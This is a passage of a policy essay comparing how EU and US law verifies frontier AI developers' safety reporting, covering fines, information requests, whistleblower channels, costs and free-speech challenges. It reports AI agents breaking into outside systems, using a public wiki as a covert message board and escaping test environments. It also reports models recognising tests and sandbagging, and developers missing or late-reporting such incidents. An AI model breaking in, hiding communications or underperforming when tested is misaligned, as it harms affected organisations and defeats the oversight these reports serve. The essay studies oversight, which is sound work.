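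Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores an order, refuses access to a model, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. The Commission takes commitments made under the Code of Practice into account when it sets the amount.

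The accused company has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose one, but each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The AI Act caps fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models at 3% of turnover. Some press reports give a higher maximum, such as the 7% mentioned in a Reuters interview carried in Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026). The 7% limit applies to banned uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation.

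### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change these powers. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and there are none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

The amendments gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, the products people use, as opposed to the models inside them. These powers cover systems made by the same company as the model inside, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The new Article 75a, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lets officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The AI Office can also impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

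A company such as OpenAI is subject to both sets of powers, because ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's own models. Inspectors investigating ChatGPT could find documents about the underlying model. Article 75a limits the use of this material to the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to allow its use in a case about the model. However, the inspection power applies only within the EU, and American developers keep most of their research staff and records in the United States.

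### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. A law firm article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, on the weekend of 29 August (Boursorama, 2026).

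More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten of them, the developers of the most advanced models, got questions on safety, and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. The total therefore appears to cover both groups, although the Mondaq article places all of the companies in the copyright group.

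In the safety requests, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. It enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work and how much time to allow for them. The guidance could matter more than the questions, because the Code of Practice lets a developer justify going without an outside evaluator, and the AI Office now has a standard for judging that decision.

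Developers had to answer the Commission's requests about their models, even though the heading, "Simple request for information", caused confusion about this. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used the same phrase when he declined to name the recipients, as TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported. Article 91, which governs requests about models, states that the developer "shall supply the information requested" and makes no exception for simple requests. A developer that ignored its letter could be fined under Article 101. Companies may ignore a "simple request" only under Article 75a, which covers AI systems and requires any answer they do give to be accurate.

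For weeks the Commission would not confirm whether it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems in July. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission said the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers were among the recipients. The requests are especially important for the Chinese companies, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code and so have not promised to send model reports.

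The Commission has not published the answers, and little is known about them. Virkkunen said on 9 October that she was assessing them, and the Commission was still doing so on 4 December. It has not announced a fine or an order under these powers, though Regnier warned on 11 September that it could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

### Who does the work in Brussels

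*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. In an earlier reply to the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The difference between 36 and "over 40" could come from staff turnover or a different way of counting, and it matters little in practice.

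Either number gives the unit about four people for each of the ten companies that got safety questions. Those four would have to read the company's safety framework, its model reports and every update, follow up on its incidents, and run any tests the Commission wanted to do itself. Four people may be enough to spot a weak report, but hardly enough to repeat a developer's evaluations. The work would get harder if, as some expect, tens of models pass the EU's compute threshold.

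A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which recently held its first meeting, supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, Cornelißen reports.

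The AI Office has issued a tender for technical help on AI safety so that it can expand its own testing. One part covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission's help pages for the Act. If officials test a model through the developer's servers, they have to trust that it is the same model customers use. They could avoid this problem by demanding the weights and running the model on their own machines, but the Commission would then need a large computing cluster and security good enough to protect a file that foreign intelligence services would like to steal.

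### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Commission also opened three reporting channels for outsiders around the start of enforcement. The channels differ in who can use them and what those people can report.

| Route | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on someone else's model | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models | No |
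| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | Models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |

Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), downstream providers can complain about missing documentation, unreported incidents and failures to assess systemic risk. A company must sign a form and email it with enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. PPC Land points out that the developer can get access to the file to defend itself. Few companies will want to sign a complaint against a supplier whose model their product needs to work.

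None of the routes suits the victim of an attack by a model. The general complaints tool excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, and the downstream channel is only for companies that build on the model. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital could still write to the AI Office, but it would have no formal way to complain that the developer had not reported the incident.

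The whistleblower tool is more promising for detecting concealment, because employees know about tests that nobody else has seen. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The AI Act extends the EU's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act.

Many of the best-placed employees work in California, where SB 53 has its own protections for staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the developer has broken SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by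 clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to each person who uses it about what the company is doing in response.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover engineers outside the safety teams, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They also do not cover disclosures to foreign authorities. If a safety researcher in San Francisco noticed a false statement in a model report to the AI Office, SB 53 would protect them for telling California authorities, but not for telling the AI Office. Illinois's frontier law also protects whistleblowers, while New York's has no such provisions.

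### Who can check anything in the United States

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation. A violation can be a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with annual revenue of $400 million would break the law by hiding a critical safety incident but owe no penalty under it.

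For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. The EU's maximum is 600 times as high relative to revenue. California could find several violations in one case, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the penalty alone would not make a large developer reconsider a profitable release. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive incident reports directly, so investigations should at least start sooner after a report.

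SB 53 does not let any agency inspect a developer or test its models. The Attorney General must rely on general investigative powers, as Bonta's office did when it subpoenaed OpenAI two months before suing the company. Such powers work best when investigators already suspect something, so they are a poor substitute for the AI Office's ability to ask, without first building a case, how a company protects its model weights.

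#### Auditors

Illinois will be the only state with routine outside checks when its annual audits begin in 2028. An auditor can compare a company's published framework with what the company did, which neither the public nor a state agency can do from the published documents. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Charlie Bullock worried that evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill would compete to be cheap and undemanding, and the same concern applies here. The EU avoids this problem in the Commission's own evaluations because the Commission picks the experts.

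California enacted laws in 2026 on AI verification bodies and auditors. These laws may help create a profession of AI auditors that other rules can rely on, including the FRONTIER Act's provisions for licensed verification organisations. However, they do not make California the second state to require audits of frontier developers.

Few people are qualified for this work, and regulators and AI companies hire from the same small group. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

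#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the strongest investigative power at the federal level, but it has no mandate for AI safety. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

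The FTC's power complements the states' publication duties because investigators can compare a developer's published safety framework with its internal emails and test results. A large enough gap might count as deception. But deception is hard to prove when a company says little, and the FTC cannot make it disclose more to the public. In a first case, the agency usually obtains an order about future conduct rather than a fine, and it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

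#### CAISI

CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, has the same technical role as the AI Office in Europe but lacks its legal powers. It tests models from five leading developers with their agreement. It cannot demand a model, require a particular level of access, delay a release or fine a company for misleading it. It can test models with publicly downloadable weights without permission, but the most capable models are not available that way.

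A developer may share an unfinished model with CAISI's engineers and help them get the tests working because they cannot punish it. If the results are bad, CAISI can tell the company, and perhaps other federal agencies, but the company decides what to do about a defect that no law requires it to fix. State law also cannot require a federal body to share its findings, so California's Attorney General might never learn that CAISI's results were very different from those in a developer's published report.

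### How bad reporting comes to light

A developer's own filings sometimes contradict each other. Suppose a company estimates its training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold, and sends no notification. With 20,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draw one kilowatt, as in the earlier examples, the run would take 13 days and use about 6 gigawatt-hours. If the company's technical documentation gives 12 gigawatt-hours, the chips probably ran for 25 days and performed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. The AI Office could then ask the company to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause, such as a failed run included in the energy figure.

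American officials have less to compare than their EU counterparts, since developers do not have to report compute or energy use to the states. Officials can compare a transparency report with the company's framework, its internal-use summaries and its earlier reports. Only the EU can check Californian and EU filings against each other, because the AI Office can read everything that developers publish in California, but California cannot read the model reports submitted to the AI Office.

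| Source of evidence | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent filings | Notifications, frameworks, model reports, and documentation on request | Published frameworks and reports; incident reports and internal-use summaries sent to states |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous tool; ban on retaliation | Protections in California and Illinois; anonymous internal channels at large developers in California |
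| Outside evaluators | Experts appointed by the Commission; evaluators' reports attached to model reports | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028; CAISI tests by agreement |
| Compulsory questions | Requests under Article 91, without any suspicion of a breach | Subpoenas from state attorneys general and the FTC, under general laws |

Authorities have more difficulty finding information a company left out than a contradiction in what it reported, because they have no document to question. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the EU, and the incident became public only when researchers described it on 11 September, about four months after it happened. By then the AI Office had sent its first requests for information.

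It can also be hard to prove that a report was late. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report. Regnier would not say when it arrived. According to an account cited by Cornelißen, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation. To decide whether the company reported "without undue delay", the Commission has to establish when OpenAI's staff first understood what had happened, and the best evidence is in the company's internal messages. The AI Office can request those messages under Article 91, but it would depend on the company to search for them honestly unless an employee had already sent the office copies.

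## Confidentiality, cost and free speech

An authority checking what developers report needs documents that would also be useful to spies and criminals. Developers object to the risk of these documents leaking and to the cost of the paperwork. In the United States, some also argue that a duty to publish violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

### Reports as a target for theft

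A thief who copied a model report from the AI Office would learn whether the model was worth stealing and perhaps how to get around its safeguards, but would not get the model itself. The AI Office's archive is a more attractive target than a single company's reports because most leading developers have promised to send the office theirs.

The American states collect much less. An incident report in California is a few lines long, so the more sensitive documents are the summaries of risk from internal use, which could reveal a dangerous model that a company has not announced. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish these risk assessments, but an amendment replaced this requirement with confidential summaries (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

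Storing reports in more places increases the risk of a breach. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. If 20 did, and each of the 21 offices holding the reports, including the federal one, had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. The bill provides for rules on secure transmission to the states, but sets no standard for how the states store the reports.

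### Who may see a report

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. It makes exceptions for cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

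California exempts whistleblowers' reports and developers' confidential filings from its public records law, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. Officials can pass a report to another part of government even if doing so poses risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must "strongly consider" those risks.

The FRONTIER Act protects developers' filings from disclosure less consistently. The U.S. House of Representatives text exempts material about very large developers' outside assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law. It does not exempt incident reports, internal-use summaries or the unredacted frameworks that developers would have to file. The Commerce Department could still withhold these under the law's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, but it might have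 to defend that decision in court.

The bill also gives developers more room to redact than California does. They could remove their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from a published safety framework, even though such a framework mostly consists of those mechanisms. The rule for outside assessors' reports is better because it limits redactions to what is reasonably necessary and lets an attorney general who thinks one goes too far ask the Under Secretary to review it. Applying the same rule to frameworks would make sense.

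Another provision covers limited releases such as Anthropic's Mythos preview. A developer that gave customers a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could send its transparency report to the Under Secretary and delay publishing it until it released the model without those terms. The government would get the report on time, and the developer would not have to publicly disclose a dangerous ability before its customers had fixed their software.

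In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department asked the public how it should collect and store sensitive data from companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Defense Production Act would have stopped officials from publishing companies' answers, but that ban would not have protected the data from hackers.

An authority can limit the damage from a theft by collecting less. Officials could read the most dangerous test transcripts on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to, and keep only the scores and their own conclusions. This would make it harder to return to a transcript later or compare it with another company's, but that seems acceptable if it keeps weapon instructions out of government files. The AI Office should still collect ordinary test methods, which it needs to know whether two companies' scores mean the same thing.

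### What reporting costs

The best official estimate, from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, is that reporting would take each of 15 companies about 330 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost each company about $66,000 a year.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the average speed in the earlier examples. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million, or about 2,100 times as much as the paperwork.

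However, the Commerce estimate covers only a survey, and a safety framework and model report take more work. There seems to be no official cost estimate for the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added after the Commission assessed the costs of its original proposal in 2021. As a rough guess, if ten employees each spent a quarter of their time on the documents, and each employee costs the company $300,000 a year, the total would be $750,000 a year.

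| Training compute | Cost of renting the chips | $750,000 as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | 540% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 5% |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million | 1.5% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | 0.5% |

These figures leave out failed experiments, salaries for research staff and the cost of safety tests, but they still show why the objection has some merit for smaller companies. Writing a good safety framework takes about the same effort whether the model cost $14 million or $139 million to train, so the burden is proportionally heavier for the cheaper model. At 10²³ FLOP, where the EU's basic duties begin, the full set of documents would cost five times as much as the training. But the EU requires only the basic documents at that level, and it exempts many open-source developers from some of them.

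The American laws reduce the burden mainly through revenue thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025) lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim in its findings. For a company just above the state's $500 million threshold, documents costing $750,000 would take 0.15% of annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's lower threshold could cover a company with only $17 million in annual revenue, for which the same documents would cost more than 4% of revenue. But the Act would cover that company only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so it could presumably afford them.

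The bill gives a company at least 90 days to write its framework after it first counts as large. It would also fund the federal register with a fee charged only to large developers. Because these tiers give the biggest companies the most to do, reporting is unlikely to protect them from competition.

Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits, which may cost developers more than the reporting itself. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), a House bill from March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for publishing information on how developers train and test the largest models. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, said the bill seemed more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. Its lead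 Democratic sponsor, Don Beyer, said it would not make companies give away their "secret sauce". Even if the bill protects trade secrets from competitors, copyright owners could use a list of data sources to decide whom to sue.

### Several filings for one event

From January 2027, a developer could have to report the same serious incident to New York, Illinois, California and the AI Office, with deadlines ranging from two to 15 days. The forms are short, but the first may be due while the developer's engineers are still trying to contain the problem.

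The state requirements could also diverge. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can issue rules to implement the RAISE Act, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature for updates to SB 53's definitions. If New York issued a new rule, a company using one form for both states might then need two. Companies have asked Congress for a single federal standard partly for this reason, though the bills that would create one also raise the dispute over preempting state law.

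California's SB 53 offers a partial solution by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply with the federal requirements instead. Without a federal reporting duty, the office has no obvious candidate to designate, and it cannot designate EU law.

The FRONTIER Act would have developers file once with the Under Secretary, who would pass the reports to any state attorney general who opted in. This would save developers work but increase the risk of the reports being stolen. A common form would save nearly as much work without centralising the reports. The first report under the EU's Code already contains most of what the states require, so a developer would need to add only why the event met the state's definition and whether it involved internal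 use.

### The tests for compelled speech

When an American government forces a company to publish something, it regulates the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a court challenge depends heavily on which test the judge applies.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
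| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

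Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but usually survive review under *Zauderer*. Courts applied *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses until 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring pregnancy centres to post notices about their services, partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since read "controversial" broadly. It has struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 it blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. It suggested that the state could require the companies to disclose their existing policies, but could not make them address politically disputed categories that the state had chosen.

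### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI sued California over AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer used synthetic data. On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

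xAI argued that California wanted to influence its models' views by exposing what they had trained on. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He considered the summary commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. Someone who wanted medical answers, for instance, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data.

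Bernal was inclined to find the summary factual and uncontroversial, but still applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than necessary.

The company also said the law would expose its trade secrets. This argument failed for now because xAI had not described the secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. A developer that could identify a specific unusual method might do better. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, are among the companies working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* from CAIDP, a group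 campaigning for the law.

xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI could lead courts to strike down other AI transparency laws. Such a ruling would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, although judges there might find it persuasive. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports California on this point. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*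 argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

### A climate ruling and safety reports

A Ninth Circuit decision of 9 November on climate disclosure may matter more for SB 53 than the xAI case does. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court separated three kinds of information:

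- A company's emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys are commercial speech, and California can probably require companies to disclose them.
- Emissions by suppliers and customers are not commercial speech, and the requirement to disclose them probably fails strict scrutiny.
- Reports on the financial risks of climate change probably fail too, because they require predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

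By this reasoning, AB 2013 looks fairly safe, since a developer knows what data it used. The basic facts in an SB 53 transparency report, such as a model's release date and use restrictions, also look fairly safe. The published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable because a developer has to judge how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster, and people disagree strongly about that.

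California would have a reasonable answer to a free-speech challenge. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise, in its own words, assessments it made under its own framework, and a test result is a fact about a product the developer sells. The state's position is weaker on the framework itself, because the law requires the framework to cover ten subjects whether or not the developer already had a policy on them.

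The climate ruling is preliminary, and the judges split 2–1 on part of it. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, Judge Bennett would have blocked even the requirement that companies report their own emissions, on the grounds that facts do not become commercial speech merely because investors find them useful. If a higher court adopted that view, AB 2013 would also be at risk of being blocked.

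Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to the product rather than judgements, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For frontier models, a law could require developers to publish which tests they ran, how they ran them and what the scores were. Readers could then judge the risk for themselves, but the scores may mean little without the developer's explanation.

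### Why confidential reports may fare better

The government uses a confidential report to investigate or respond to a problem, and the company does not have to address the public. Companies file tax returns and accident reports on much the same basis. A court that thought California had gone too far in requiring publication might even point to confidential reporting as the less restrictive option.

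But confidentiality does not always protect a reporting law from a free speech challenge. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, although those reports were confidential and went to the attorney general only on request. The court objected that companies had to give opinions about harmful content and reduce children's exposure to it, which came close to making them censors. Requiring a developer to report that a model escaped from a test does not raise that problem.

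SB 53's incident reporting requirement therefore seems the easiest to defend, since the reports are confidential and mostly factual. The internal-use summaries are also confidential but contain predictions. If a court struck down the published risk assessments, California could ask for the same assessments privately, but competitors and researchers could no longer check them.

### The question in Europe

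EU law protects companies' freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business, but allows proportionate limits on both. A developer challenging a reporting duty would therefore argue mainly that the duty went further than its purpose required, without first having to establish whether a report was commercial speech. Trade secrets get similar treatment. In a 2024 competition case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that disclosure of trade secrets must be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

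The EU also requires less publication. A California State Senate press release presented SB 53's public disclosures as an advantage over the EU's, which companies make privately to an agency. Requiring public disclosure also makes SB 53 easier to challenge. The Code of Practice calls for public summaries only where necessary, which is similar to the limit a European court would apply.

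## Whether reporting improves oversight

The paperwork, the risk of leaks and the burden on companies' speech are worth accepting only if reports change what somebody does about a dangerous model. That requires the developer to know the relevant fact and report it truthfully, the authority to understand it, and someone to then act differently because of it. That person could be an official, but also a legislator, a customer or one of the developer's own managers.

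Suppose three of these four links each hold 90% of the time and the fourth holds 30% of the time. If they are independent, the whole chain holds about 22% of the time (0.9³ × 0.3). Making the three stronger links perfect would raise that to only 30%, but doubling the weakest to 60% would raise it to 44%. A reporting law can therefore strengthen some links and still achieve little because another link is much weaker.

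Reporting can sometimes help even before anyone reads the report, because a company that has to describe how it handles a risk may notice a problem while writing the description and fix it.

### The case for reporting

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which he convened after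 the veto.

By this argument, reporting can be worthwhile even if no single report prevents a disaster. A legislature that knew how often and why models escape from test environments could write a better law about those environments. The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a first step and expresses hope that California's experience will inform federal policy.

The argument works only if the reports contain evidence that would help a legislator choose between policies. An SB 53 incident report, which includes a date and a short description, contains little such evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know to learn from it: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. California's form does not request any of this information.

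Four years ago there were no frontier reporting laws to study, so the early case for them was theoretical. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expected reporting to make people aware of risks, push developers towards safer practices and give governments enough information to regulate sensibly. They pointed out that early drafts of the EU AI Act failed to address general-purpose models because legislators had not anticipated them. Several of the writers worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did his part of the work there, so the idea had some early support inside the industry.

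Kolt and colleagues also wanted developers to learn from one another. Under their principle of reciprocity, a developer that contributed reports on risks, incidents and safeguards would receive other developers' reports, while commercially sensitive details of training would go only to government. The duties now in force don't create such an exchange. Developers report to an authority or the public, and a company that finds a flaw in a common type of test environment has no legal duty to warn its competitors.

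Arnold and Llerena also make an argument about models that only their developers can use. Developers will probably be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If those models speed up the development of their successors, the gap between what companies and governments know will keep growing. Reporting is one of the few ways to narrow that gap without putting officials inside the laboratories.

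### The case against

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, which are the kind of document that the laws require. He did not think the reports made the company careful enough. He resigned in 2026 and argued that people who worry about AI companies should look deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the companies' culture. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the argument in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that companies determined to game rules will always be able to, but he still wants the rules.

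A related worry is that the laws mainly require what companies already did. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The laws could still have more effect on companies that published little, and they make it harder for the others to stop publishing.

Incomplete reports might also do harm by directing officials' attention to the wrong models. Kolt and colleagues list deliberate or accidental misreporting among the main obstacles to their own proposal. Suppose officials can test four of 40 models a year, and two of the 40 have a serious hidden flaw. If they choose at random, they can expect to find 2 × 4/40 = 0.2 flaws a year. If reports let them narrow the choice to ten models that include both flawed ones, the figure rises to 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. But if reassuring reports from the developers of the flawed models kept both out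 of the ten, officials would find neither flaw. An authority should therefore reserve some of its tests for models whose reports look fine.

A company cannot report problems it never looked for, and Kolt and colleagues share Arnold and Llerena's concern that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Incident deadlines have the same weakness. The EU Code's deadlines start only when a developer learns that its model was involved, so they may never start for a company that doesn't search its logs.

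Arnold and Llerena also doubt that state agencies can use the information they receive, writing that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs". A report about a model with alarming abilities would achieve little if it stayed with an Illinois emergency agency. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use reports, since the federal government would have to deal with most threats to national security.

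Kolt and colleagues, Arnold and Llerena, and Mowshowitz all argue that these problems call for additions to reporting, such as audits, investigators or protection for companies that report honestly, rather than for less reporting. Whether they are right depends on how well the links work in practice.

### Whether developers know what their models have done

A developer may not know about all of its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins that it disclosed on 30 July. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit evaluator. It contained a fourth break-in, which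 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, in two stages:

- A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9% of them.
- Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic could not have reported the January incident for about seven months, however honest it was. METR's request for transcripts led the company to the incident, which its own search had missed. This supports the idea that preparing information for an outsider can help even before the outsider reads it. A law that only required the company to list known incidents would not have led to the discovery.

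Another example comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July and explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it from a personal security blog, highlights a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. As a result, the company revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks, which had given readers too favourable a picture.

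Developers can also run the right test and get a misleading answer. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's concern that models recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and behave differently when they do. A model might "sandbag", or perform below its real ability in a dangerous subject. Anthropic says its methods for measuring this are imperfect. A developer could then send an authority a complete and honest report of incorrect results, and an audit of the paperwork would not reveal the error.

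Most reporting laws are therefore written as if this link were stronger than it is. The laws could require developers to meet the minimum standard of testing that Arnold and Llerena propose, and also to keep logs and search them in a specified way.

### How much developers disclose

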